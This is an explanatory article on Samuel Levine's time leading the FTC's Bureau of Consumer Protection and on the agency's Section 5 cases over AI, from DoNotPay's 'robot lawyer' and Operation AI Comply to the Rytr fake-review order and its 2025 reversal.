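# Samuel Levine and the FTC's consumer-protection cases on AI

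## Levine's argument that consumer law already covers AI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the United States agency that enforces competition and consumer-protection law across most of the economy. Its main consumer statute, Section 5 of the FTC Act, forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Samuel Levine, who directed the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection from 2021 to 2025, argued that this law already applied to artificial intelligence, though it long predates chatbots. He wanted the FTC to use it early because he believed the agency had once trusted a young technology industry to regulate itself on internet privacy, and that this had harmed the public.

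At Harvard Law School, Levine led efforts to challenge illegal foreclosures, and as an assistant attorney general in Illinois he prosecuted predatory for-profit colleges. He then worked at the FTC as an enforcement attorney in its Midwest office and as an adviser to Commissioner Rohit Chopra before taking over the Bureau. He spent 2025 as a senior fellow at a consumer-law center at UC Berkeley. He has run the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection since January 2026, according to the department's *DCWP Commissioner* page.

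Levine had no vote at the FTC. The Bureau's staff investigate companies and recommend action, and the Commission, a panel of up to five members, votes on whether to sue, settle or write a rule. "Levine's cases" is therefore shorthand for actions the Commission took, most of them under Lina Khan, who was chair for nearly all of his tenure. *The Case for Resurrecting the FTC Act's Penalty Offense Authority*, a 2021 law-review article by Chopra and Levine, describes two routes for a case. The Commission can sue in federal district court, or it can bring the case before an administrative law judge inside the agency, whose decision the commissioners and then a federal appeals court can review. Many companies instead settle by signing a consent order, which binds them but usually means that no court rules on the legal theory.

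### The two tests in Section 5

A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it can affect what people buy or do. A company deceives its customers if it advertises that its AI stock picker beats the market when it does not. Advertisers must also have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, a duty known as substantiation. A company that lacks this evidence can lose a case even if nobody shows the claim to be false.

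A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. For example, if a shop's face-matching cameras wrongly mark customers as thieves, the customers cannot avoid the injury because they do not know the software is running. The case would then depend on whether the benefit of preventing thefts outweighs that injury.

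Most of the dispute over Levine's record concerns the FTC's unfairness standard, because it applies even to conduct that nobody advertised or promised anything about. Swift (2023), in *FTC consumer protection chief Levine sees 'paradigm shift' in US privacy enforcement*, noted that the agency had rarely used the standard before. Levine thought it was too narrow. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness starts from the presumption that markets correct themselves, and Chopra and Levine wrote that the standard had hampered the agency ever since. Critics later accused Levine of stretching it beyond its limits.

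### What AMG Capital took away

On April 22, 2021, the Supreme Court limited the FTC's ability to recover money under existing law. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission ask a federal court for a permanent injunction, and for decades courts had read it as also allowing them to order refunds and strip illegal profits. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Court held unanimously that the section did not authorize such orders. By Chopra and Levine's count, nearly 88 percent of the agency's consumer-protection lawsuits in 2018 were brought either under Section 13(b) or in the administrative forum, and the administrative cases brought in no money.

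Section 19, the remaining way to get refunds, is direct only where a company has broken a trade regulation rule, an FTC rule that defines specific unfair or deceptive practices. Without such a rule, the Commission must first win a final administrative order and then persuade a federal court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That is manageable against a swindler but looks much harder against a company doing something new with an algorithm.

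Chopra and Levine proposed to fill part of the gap with a power that the agency had shelved in the 1980s. A first violation of Section 5 ordinarily carries no fine. But once the Commission has condemned a practice in a litigated order, any other company that knowingly does the same thing faces civil penalties, which were up to $43,280 per violation when they wrote. The Commission can give companies that knowledge by mailing a notice to a whole industry. Chopra and Levine thought these penalties would deter better than the power the Court removed, because a company that only hands back its gains is no worse off for having cheated. Moore and van Laack (2021) recount in *The FTC Resurrects Its Penalty Offense Authority in a Big Way* that the two drafted the proposal while *AMG* was still pending.

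In October 2021 the Commission voted 5–0 to issue such notices about money-making claims. Levine's *A Record of Results for American Consumers* (2024) listed six recipients that the agency had since acted against, including WealthPress, an investment-advice seller that boasted of a proprietary algorithm.

Both substitutes have limits. Penalties are fines, and the FTC needs separate authority to obtain refunds. Consent orders do not count as condemnations, so the FTC cannot use a settled AI case, however novel, to support a notice to anyone else. Trade regulation rules let the FTC seek both penalties and refunds, which helps explain its later rules on impersonation and fake reviews, but they take years to write. In June 2024 Levine was still telling Axios that Congress needed to restore the FTC's lost power to return money to scam victims. This significantly qualifies the claim that the law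 already covers AI, because the law could forbid a fraud without getting victims their money back.

### The warning on self-regulation

Levine presented the historical half of his argument on September 19, 2023, at the annual conference of the National Advertising Division, the body through which the advertising industry polices its own claims. He attacked self-regulation in the speech, but used the division as his example of how to do it well.

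*A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation* (Levine, 2023) began with the Commission's 3-to-2 vote in 2000 to ask Congress to write a set of "fair information principles" into law. Less than eighteen months later, under a new chairman, Timothy Muris, the Commission dropped the request, citing the progress of industry's own efforts. It undertook instead to make online services disclose and obey their privacy policies. In 2012 the Commission again asked Congress for a privacy law, which Congress had still not passed when Levine spoke.

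Levine then described what he thought had followed from these policy choices, which he called "grave mistakes." Companies could track where people worship and whether they were trying to conceive. Losses to fraud that began on social media rose 18-fold between 2017 and 2021. Clickbait tuned by surveillance had replaced much of the local press, and teenagers, especially girls, were in a mental health crisis. He also cited survey figures showing that eight in ten adults felt they had little or no control over how companies used their information, and that only about one in five regularly read privacy policies.

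Some items on the list support the argument only weakly. Unlimited tracking follows fairly directly from having no limits on tracking. It is much harder to see how a privacy statute would have kept local newspapers in business, and Levine's only claim about teenagers was that many people partly blame social media.

Levine gives a better account of when self-regulation works. He says it needs clear policy aims, an independent body to make and enforce the rules, and, most important to him, a clear law with an outside enforcer. He had some evidence for this from the same history. Industry's privacy programs sped up after the FTC asked Congress for a law in 2000, and they collapsed once it stopped asking. The National Advertising Division meets the conditions. Its aim is truthful advertising, the FTC backs it, and companies have good reason to report a competitor that lies.

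AI in 2023 had little of this. Levine said there was no agreement even on the aims, citing the tradeoffs around transparency, the reporting of a system's weaknesses and the rights of creators. The incentives were wrong too. An advertiser gains by exposing a rival's false claim, but AI companies were all rewriting their privacy policies to take in more data, and that kind of competition will not produce a watchdog. Levine concluded that one failure of self-regulation was now causing another.

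He offered three principles for doing it differently:

- Keep markets open to newcomers. He cited the FTC's suit against the merger of the chip companies Nvidia and Arm, and a proposed ban on noncompete clauses.
- Use existing law at once. Anyone who uses AI to defraud the public, claims to use it, or helps others do so can be liable. Companies must be able to back up what they claim for AI and must check that automated decisions do not produce unlawful bias.
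- Adapt the toolkit, with new rules on impersonation and fake reviews, possible rules on algorithmic decisions, and more technologists on the staff.

Levine still had few cases to support the second principle. He could cite WealthPress and a month-old restraining order against Automators AI, which had promised to make its customers rich. His only bias case was against Passport, a car dealership group that the FTC had accused of discriminating against Black and Latino customers. He presented it as groundwork for a future case about algorithms.

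When he returned to the conference in September 2024, Levine said that the FTC would not create a "regulatory sandbox" for AI, where companies could try out products under relaxed rules. He said he had made this clear the year before, though the term does not appear in the earlier speech. He also denied that the agency was "anti-AI." He made the standard argument for policing advertisements, that if false claims about AI go unpunished, companies with real products lose customers to companies with invented ones.

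### "No AI exemption"

The slogan associated with this position, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," is Khan's. The FTC (2023) quoted it when announcing a joint statement on automated systems, issued on April 25, 2023 with the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Khan used nearly the same words in September 2024, in the press release for Operation AI Comply, a group of cases about AI claims.

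Levine told Axios that "the law hasn't changed" and that companies using AI tools had the same obligations as before. He doubted that the country needed a "Bureau of AI," because AI was spreading into every market the FTC already watched.

The joint statement created no new duties. The four agencies declared that "existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems," as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Potential for Unlawful Bias and Discrimination* (2023), and promised to watch for unlawful bias in credit, housing and employment. Mayer Brown's *US FTC, DOJ, EEOC, and CFPB Release Joint Statement on AI* (2023) reports that they flagged several sources of bias, including training data and "black box" models whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. The FTC had the weakest legal basis of the four for policing bias, because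 Section 5 does not mention discrimination, while the other agencies enforce statutes that do.

### How well the internet analogy holds

Muris had a better case for his 2001 decision than Levine's history suggests. Levine makes it sound like a surrender. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) granted that a privacy law could raise confidence in the internet and give the fifty states one set of rules, but he thought it was too soon to write a workable one. Congress had recently required banks to send customers privacy notices, and the result was discouraging: "Acres of trees died to produce a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices." According to Washington Technology's summary of the speech in *Infotech and the Law* (2001), he also objected that data collected offline could do as much harm and that a slowing internet economy should not bear new costs.

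Muris did promise 50 percent more resources for privacy work and a national do-not-call list. ClickZ's *Privacy Advocates Pleased by New FTC Agenda* quoted Jason Catlett, who ran a privacy advocacy firm, as "mostly very pleased." The list was created, and in 2024 Levine used complaints people made under it to measure his own progress against robocalls.

The law the Commission wanted from Congress in 2000, which never passed, might also have entrenched an approach that Levine rejects. It would have adopted the principles of notice, choice, access and security. Notice and choice rely on companies publishing policies and consumers agreeing to them, an approach Levine told Swift was "built on a fiction." Levine could fairly answer that a weak law can be strengthened, and that even the threat of one had kept industry's efforts alive.

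A harder problem for Levine's argument is that Muris also relied on existing law, declining to ask for new legislation and promising to enforce what he had. If that approach failed for privacy, existing law may not be enough for AI either. But the two men relied on different parts of Section 5. Muris planned mainly to use the ban on deception to hold companies to their promises. Levine wanted to use the ban on unfair practices, backed by rules, to set limits that no privacy policy could waive, and he also wanted Congress to act. *After Notice and Choice*, a 2025 paper by Khan, Levine and Nguyen, made the scholarly case for this approach and blamed the agency's older one on outdated assumptions about self-correcting markets.

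His successor, Christopher Mufarrige, answered at the same advertising conference that September. In *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*, Mufarrige (2025) said that calls for AI rules in advance treat a new technology as guilty until proven innocent. He accused the previous Commission of behaving like "a roving legislature" and of cutting the unfairness analysis short. He also dismissed "facile articles" that recast settlements as substantive privacy law, citing Khan, Levine and Nguyen in a footnote. Against Levine's list of harms, he pointed to the benefits of free online services that run on data, citing an estimate that ten digital services are worth $1.29 trillion a year to American consumers.

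That criticism is fair, since the unfairness test requires weighing benefits and the 2023 speech does not do so. But the figure measures the value of the services, not how much of that value would have been lost under a law limiting what companies could collect.

The two directors hardly differ on deception. Mufarrige kept suing companies over false claims about AI, and he too spoke of enforcing "the laws on the books," though he meant that the FTC should not go beyond them. He dropped the rest of Levine's program. The Commission closed the AI-related rulemakings it had inherited, and Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026) reported that Mufarrige told a Washington conference in January 2026 that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among future rules. The White House had gone further in July 2025, when its AI Action Plan directed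 the FTC to review the investigations and orders from Levine's years and to seek changes to any that unduly burden AI innovation. In Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve*, Levine predicted a "free-for-all" in which the best-connected companies would win relief from the law.

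## False claims about what AI can do: Operation AI Comply and related cases

Levine and Mufarrige come closest to agreeing on cases against companies that lie about what their AI can do. The FTC needs only the ban on deception to bring these cases, and commissioners approved nearly all of them unanimously. The best-known are the five in Operation AI Comply, which the FTC announced on September 25, 2024. DoNotPay sold an "AI lawyer." Ascend Ecom, FBA Machine and Ecommerce Empire Builders promised people an income from online stores that AI would help run. Rytr sold a tool that could write fake reviews. The Commission split only on the Rytr case, voting 3–2, and a later Commission reversed that decision.

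FTC staff had warned advertisers a year and a half earlier, in a February 2023 post titled "Keep your AI claims in check." They said they would ask whether an AI product does what the advertisement says, whether the company can prove that it beats a product without AI, and whether the product uses AI at all.

### DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay charged $36 every two months for what it called "the world's first robot lawyer." The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, reproduces advertisements promising that users could sue anyone at the press of a button and send an "ironclad" demand letter. The website also displayed a quotation equating the service with human lawyers. It credited the quotation to the Los Angeles Times, but the words came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site the newspaper hosts for young people.

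Customers got much less. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault typed a short phrase about the incident. The chatbot gave the same irrelevant reply about their profile settings to anything they added at the end of the chat. The service then produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that refusing to settle could be costly.

The deception test starts with what the company represented. "Robot lawyer" alone might pass as puffery, a boast that no sensible customer takes literally. The FTC therefore broke the claim down into tasks that lawyers do. DoNotPay had implied that its software applied the relevant law to each customer's facts, checked for problems such as statutes of limitations, and found legal violations on business websites.

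DoNotPay's advertisements make it hard to argue that a reasonable consumer would not have been misled. In them, the company warned people against "iffy" letter templates and said that handling an assault claim alone "may not be the best approach." A reader without legal training had little reason to suspect that the product was itself close to a template.

The claims were plainly material, since customers were paying for legal competence. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) added that customers could lose more than the subscription fee. They had probably relied on poor contracts and court filings, and he thought the results could be "ruinous."

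The FTC's strongest evidence concerned DoNotPay's lack of support for its claims. The company had not tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality of most of the documents and advice, and it had hired no lawyers to do so. The service combined a language model, chatbot software and a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, none of which had been trained on a comprehensive, current body of law.

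The FTC therefore alleged that the lawyer claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Being able to allege that they were unsubstantiated made the case much easier to bring, and the complaint includes no FTC test of the letters. In a separate count, the FTC alleged outright falsehoods, because DoNotPay could not check a website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, and its basic membership lacked several advertised features.

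DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. It agreed to pay $193,000, equal to about 5,400 of its two-month subscription payments, and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. For 20 years, it may not claim without evidence that a product performs like a lawyer or any other professional. The Commission voted 5–0 for the settlement in September 2024 and, as the FTC announced, 5–0 to make it final in January 2025.

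Two outside groups asked for a stricter order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted disclaimers, an explanation of how the AI worked and limits on data collection. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits before and after launch. The FTC (2025) declined these requests, replying that the duty to hold evidence was enough and that the order fit the allegations. This shows a limit of deception cases, since the order can make DoNotPay describe its product honestly but does not require the company to improve it.

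The commissioners agreed for somewhat different reasons. Ferguson wrote that the FTC was holding an AI company to the same standard as any other business, not regulating "AI qua AI." He refused to endorse the State Bar of California's claim that DoNotPay was practicing law without a license. The FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) also includes a statement by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, which Khan joined. Holyoak did not want the case to discourage cheaper alternatives to lawyers, and cited Utah's "sandbox" for new legal services in a footnote. That same month, Levine ruled out a sandbox for AI at the FTC.

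### The online-store schemes

The three store schemes involved far more money. Some customers paid tens of thousands of dollars or more for a store on a site such as Amazon or Walmart that would supposedly earn them passive income.

Ascend Ecom said its software and AI would help produce a five-figure monthly income by the second year. The FTC alleged that almost no customers earned that much and that the scheme took at least $25 million. Ascend also guaranteed that it would buy stores back, then threatened to withhold the buyback from people who left bad reviews. FBA Machine promised a "7-figure business" and cost customers more than $15.9 million. Ecommerce Empire Builders advertised earnings of $10,000 a month, and charged almost $2,000 for some training programs and as much as $35,000 for a store.

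The Commission voted 5–0 to sue in each case, and federal courts temporarily halted all three schemes and put receivers in charge. FBA Machine's owner, Bratislav Rozenfeld, later agreed to a $15.7 million judgment and a permanent ban on selling business opportunities. DiResta (2026) reports in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the settlement suspended part of the judgment because the defendants could not pay it. According to the FTC, the owner of Ecommerce Empire Builders, Peter Prusinowski, accepted a similar ban in May 2025 and agreed to hand over assets for refunds.

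The complaint against Rozenfeld would hardly change without the AI claims, because he had lied about earnings. He had run his scheme since 2021 under the name Passive Scaling. When customers demanded refunds and sued, he renamed it FBA Machine in 2023 and began advertising "AI-powered" tools. The FTC sued him in June 2024, three months before it counted his case in the sweep.

Levine could answer that the cases were meant to show that fraud sold as AI is still fraud, and that the AI label helps sell it because few buyers can judge the software. But the store cases do little to show that Section 5 can handle harder questions about AI. They depended on whether customers made the money they had been promised, and the FTC was bringing cases like that long before sellers advertised AI.

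### Claims about measured performance

Three settlements from the last months of Levine's tenure come closer to testing the technology itself. All five commissioners voted for each of them.

Evolv sells weapons scanners to schools and other venues. It claimed that AI let its scanners detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects, so that people could walk through without emptying their bags. The FTC's complaint of November 2024 described a school where a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. When the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false-alarm rate reached 50 percent. Setting any scanner to catch more knives also makes it flag more harmless objects, such as laptops. Evolv had in effect advertised that AI solved this problem, and the school's experience was good evidence that it had not. The company paid nothing, but it had to stop making unsupported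 claims and let certain schools cancel their contracts.

IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software was among the most accurate on the market, had no gender or racial bias, and had been trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 people, that the company had added altered copies of those images, and that it lacked evidence for its claims about accuracy and bias. IntelliVision paid nothing, but the order, which the FTC later made final, forbids such claims unless the company has tested the software properly.

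This gave the FTC a way around its weak authority over bias, because a company that advertises its software as unbiased is making a factual claim that it must be able to support. The approach doesn't work against a vendor that sells equally biased software but never advertises it as unbiased. That vendor would have deceived nobody, so the FTC would have to prove unfairness instead.

The accessiBe case concerned a tool that websites can install to help disabled visitors. The company said it could make any website comply with the standard accessibility guidelines. The FTC alleged that the tool failed on basics such as menus, headings and tables, and that accessiBe had passed off paid reviews as independent. The company agreed to pay $1 million. The Commission under Khan announced the settlement in January 2025 and a decision that April made it final, although Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter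 in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) dates the case to April and counts it among the new leadership's cases.

### AI moderation at NGL Labs

NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, claimed that AI moderation filtered out bullying and other harmful messages. The FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney sued in July 2024, alleging that the claim was false and that the company had marketed the app to children unlawfully. NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering anonymous messaging to anyone under 18.

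The FTC had good reason to doubt such a claim. In 2021 Congress had asked it to study whether AI could help against online harms such as fraud, harassment and deepfakes. In its June 2022 report, *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, the FTC advised great caution. It found that detection tools make mistakes, often miss context and can be biased, and that relying on them encourages companies to collect more data. The Commission voted 4–1 to send the report to Congress.

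The report is useful background to the NGL case but could not have proved it, because a general finding that automated moderation is unreliable does not establish that one company's filter fails. The finding does make NGL's confident promise to parents and teenagers harder to excuse, since the company was claiming to have solved a problem that the FTC had publicly described as unsolved.

### AI claims under Ferguson

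Ferguson became chair in January 2025. That December the Commission set aside the Rytr order, following the review in the White House's AI Action Plan, but it kept suing over false claims. In his September 2025 speech to the advertising industry, Mufarrige said the FTC would pursue people who use AI to promote frauds or who lie about their AI, and would keep red tape away from everyone else. Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, argued much as Levine had that stopping deception helps a new market grow.

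Workado is the closest match to the performance cases of Levine's time. The company claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98.3 percent accurate. In internal tests on non-academic writing, it was right only 53.2 percent of the time, according to the complaint that Mufarrige cites. Workado had said that it built the tool on a broad range of material, including blog posts, but the underlying model was designed for academic writing. Mufarrige compared the result to a coin flip, which is fair for the blog posts and web pages many customers wanted to check, but the figure does not measure the tool's accuracy on academic papers. The FTC's file number for Workado is in the same 2023 series as DoNotPay's, which suggests that the investigation began under Levine.

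Other cases had less to do with technology. Mufarrige also listed Cleo AI, a cash-advance company that agreed to pay $17 million in March 2025. The FTC had accused it of misleading customers about how much money they could get and how quickly, which would be illegal with or without software. The criticism about ordinary frauds with an AI label therefore applies to Ferguson's FTC too.

Air AI sold business coaching, along with "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer-service staff. The FTC sued in August 2025 over the company's promises of large earnings, accusing it of making false claims and breaking two trade regulation rules, on telemarketing and on business opportunities. Those rules let the agency seek refunds directly, which it cannot do under Section 5 alone. Air AI settled in March 2026, accepting an $18 million judgment and a ban on selling business opportunities.

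In May 2026 Cox Media Group and two smaller firms settled over a service called "Active Listening." They had told advertisers that it could target people, with their consent, based on conversations picked up by their phones and other devices. According to DiResta, the service used no voice data, and the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. Cox agreed to pay $880,000, and the other two $25,000 each. DLA Piper (2026) notes that without the settlements, the FTC would have needed two proceedings to get money.

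The Cox case also shows how narrow the current approach is. The FTC pursued the firms because they had lied about listening to people and about having permission. If a company really did listen and clearly disclosed it, the question would be whether the practice was unfair, and Mufarrige is much less willing than Levine was to pursue unfairness cases.

Ferguson is still critical of the industry's advertising. DLA Piper (2026) quotes him saying in December 2025 that AI companies' claims were, "not infrequently," "wildly inaccurate." But in March 2025 the FTC took down more than 300 business-guidance posts from the previous four years, including posts on AI. Small companies lost a plain explanation of their legal duties, which did not change.

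### The proposed statement on AI accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement that would apply deception law in a new way. The FTC (2026) proposed that an AI company could be deceiving its customers if it secretly steers a system's answers toward ideological goals. The FTC reasons that companies sell these systems as helpful and capable, so customers reasonably expect them to aim for the truth. Honest mistakes would not by themselves break the law. A company could protect itself by disclosing that its system has other aims, but DiResta notes that a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

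President Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025, partly to challenge state laws. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the order directed the FTC to say how Section 5 could override state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs." Its main example was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado had revised that law by the time the proposal came out, though Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) describes it as repealed.

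Supporters and critics agree that AI has no exemption from Section 5. Sayyed (2026) made this point in comments that the think tank TechFreedom published, citing DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv and Workado as proof. If a company advertised a chatbot as neutral but secretly programmed it to favor one party, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case.

The proposal goes further by inferring a promise of accuracy from general marketing. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, published on Techdirt, Fentonmiller (2026) objected that the FTC had not identified a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. An attorney of the same name was the FTC's contact for the DoNotPay settlement, and the proposal compares poorly with that case. The FTC could point to DoNotPay's specific advertisements, the missing tests and the letters customers received. Under the proposal, it would first have to show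 that "helpful" means "free of any undisclosed editorial choice," and then decide which answers were accurate.

EFF (2026), the digital-rights organization, argued in a joint comment with other groups that this would violate the First Amendment by making the government a judge of acceptable speech. It also argued that the FTC lacked the power to override the state laws, and that such a vague standard would let officials pressure AI companies informally. The free-speech objection is the strongest, because disputes about ideological bias are often disputes about what is true. That objection is also awkward for Ferguson, who wrote in the DoNotPay case that the FTC should resist "panicked calls" to become the country's AI regulator.

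The comment period closed on July 31, 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. A final policy statement would explain how the FTC reads Section 5, but it would not be a trade regulation rule, and the agency would still have to prove deception in each case.

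## AI tools that others can use to deceive: Rytr, voice cloning and chatbots

The FTC accused every company in Operation AI Comply except Rytr of lying. Rytr sold a writing tool, and the FTC wanted to hold it responsible for the fake reviews its customers could produce with it. A toolmaker usually has no contact with the people its customers might cheat, and may not know what the customers are doing. The case therefore tested how far liability under Section 5 extends beyond the person who deceives.

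### What Rytr sold

Rytr's AI writing assistant produced 43 kinds of text, from emails to story plots. One option, available from April 2021, was "Testimonial & Review." A user chose a language, a tone and a level of creativity, typed a few keywords, and received up to three reviews. The FTC's *Complaint* against Rytr reproduces several of these reviews. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo," and got a review in which a happy dog owner described less shedding and a shinier coat. Another asked about a roofing company and got a review written as if by a roofer who had been its client for over two years.

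Subscribers could generate unlimited text for $29 a month. Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had generated more than 10,000 reviews each, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. One produced over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another produced over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of more than one every 70 seconds. A subscriber who had signed up with a business email address generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

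The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers. It also alleged that offering the tool was unfair, because shoppers lose money to fake reviews they cannot recognize, honest competitors lose sales, and the tool had no benefits that outweighed these harms. Rytr settled in September 2024 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*. The FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) sets out the terms, which included no payment but barred Rytr for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or advertised for that purpose. The Commission approved the settlement 3–2, with Ferguson and Holyoak dissenting, and split the same way when it made the order final that December.

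### Means and instrumentalities since 1922

The theory behind the first charge comes from the Supreme Court's 1922 decision in *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*. A clothing company had falsely labeled its goods as wool. It argued that it had deceived nobody, since its retailers knew the labels were false. The Court held the company responsible because it had given the retailers the means to defraud shoppers.

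Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, traced how courts and the FTC had applied that idea. Some cases involved products with no honest purpose, such as punchboards made for shops to run illegal lotteries. Others involved people who write misleading sales material for others to repeat, such as the organizers of pyramid schemes. Ferguson thought Rytr fit neither pattern, because it had made no false statements and a customer could use its tool to draft an honest review.

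Ferguson wrote that a company selling something with both honest and dishonest uses can be liable only if it knows or has reason to know that the buyer will use it to break the law. In *Waltham Watch* (1963), a clockmaker licensed its famous name to a firm that used it to pass off other clocks as the clockmaker's own. The clockmaker knew and did nothing. The FTC did not allege that Rytr had such knowledge. It also did not allege that Rytr's customers had deceived anyone, an omission that *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, called unusual for this kind of charge.

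### Whether the tool had an honest use

To get around the knowledge requirement, the majority alleged that the tool had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use." Ferguson conceded that he might have supported the case if this were true, but he found it implausible, since people can ask for a draft, delete what is wrong and post the rest. He also asked why, if the tool was good only for fraud, the FTC had not found a single Rytr review that anyone had posted.

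Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, added that even an inaccurate draft can help. A dog owner who reads in a draft that a shampoo reduces shedding might remember that their own dog's shedding got worse, and say so.

Consumer Reports (2024) defended the case in a comment to the FTC. Rytr had told customers that they could produce a review in "four easy steps," none of which was editing. Because the software made up the experiences, an honest user would have to replace most of the text, which leaves little reason to use it. Truth in Advertising (2024), another consumer group, argued that ordinary consumers have no financial reason to buy such a tool, and that Rytr marketed itself to companies instead.

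Consumer Reports makes the stronger argument about how the tool worked. Truth in Advertising's point is weaker because nobody had to buy the review tool separately. It came with 42 others, and there was a free version.

But the FTC never said how many people used the tool in total. Rytr claimed on its website to have more than 8 million users across all its products, so the tool could have had a few hundred heavy users and many others who drafted an honest review or two. The usage figures make it very likely that some subscribers were planning fraud, but they don't establish that almost everyone using the tool was.

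The same figures would have better supported a charge that Rytr had reason to know of the problem. Consumer Reports argued that Rytr had "specific knowledge" of it, which goes too far, since a company can hold records that nobody reads. But a company ought to notice 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches in one month. Ferguson accepted "reason to know" as the legal standard in the middle of his dissent, but by the end he demanded proof of actual knowledge.

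Ferguson also warned that the majority's theory would make Microsoft Word illegal and threaten free speech. Consumer Reports replied that nobody has a First Amendment right to commit fraud. A general chatbot is a better comparison than Word, which does not invent satisfied customers. Consumer Reports got ChatGPT to write ten fake five-star reviews of a Washington restaurant. It still thought the law should treat ChatGPT more leniently, since ChatGPT has countless good uses and anticipating every abuse would cost much more. That is a sensible way to weigh benefits against injury, but it also means that banning Rytr's tool could do little about fake reviews, because its customers could switch to a chatbot the same day.

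### Injury, and law made through settlements

Holyoak argued that the injury in the unfairness charge was speculative because the FTC had not shown that anyone posted a Rytr review. The statute covers practices "likely to cause" injury, so Consumer Reports was right that the FTC did not need a posted review. Consumer Reports cited the FTC's successful case against Qchex, a service that let customers create checks on any bank account without verifying that they controlled it. But in that case, fraudsters had used the service to draw on other people's accounts. The FTC had the text of at least some Rytr reviews and could have searched for them online, so its failure to produce one posted example weakens its case.

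Holyoak also thought the ban was too broad. The Consumer Federation of America and two other groups had asked the FTC to make Rytr restrict bulk generation, but the FTC decided its ban was enough. The FTC told industry critics, including the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the case was "narrowly focused" and did not condemn every company that offers to generate reviews (FTC, 2024). Yet the order stopped Rytr from offering any such service, even one that had a daily limit and asked users to describe their own experience.

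Holyoak's broader complaint was that the Commission was making law through settlements. It could advance theories that a court would probably reject, and other companies would change their behavior for fear of being next. Defenders can answer that a consent order binds only the company that signs it. Rytr's decision to settle is almost no evidence that the theory was sound, because the company had little reason to fight. It took in $3.8 million in the year to May 2023 and had already withdrawn the tool by the time of the settlement, so giving up the feature was surely cheaper than litigating against a federal agency.

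### The 2025 reversal

On December 22, 2025, the two remaining commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, set the order aside. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely follows the dissents. Ferguson and Meador found that the charges did not fit any recognized form of means and instrumentalities, and that the FTC had not adequately alleged either a likely injury or a lack of benefits.

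They then cited the AI Action Plan's instruction to revisit orders that "unduly burden AI innovation." They reasoned that the Rytr order was an undue burden because it corrected no violation, but offered no evidence that it had slowed down Rytr or anyone else.

Ferguson and Meador were not entirely fair to the original case. They wrote that the complaint acknowledged that customers could use the tool to create "an editable first draft," but the paragraph they cite says only that the tool generated "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort." They also mentioned users who made hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not those who made tens of thousands. Rytr had consented to the reversal, so nobody was there to object. Holyoak's criticism of settlements applies here too, because no court has ruled on the theory.

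Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action* described the Rytr decision as the FTC's first action under the White House's AI Action Plan. The agency does not appear to have set aside another AI order under the plan since. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* counted more reopened FTC orders in 2025 than in any earlier year, but those included merger orders unrelated to AI. Ferguson and Meador cited the DoNotPay order with approval, so orders based on a company's own false claims look fairly safe from being set aside. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the agency will probably want evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness again.

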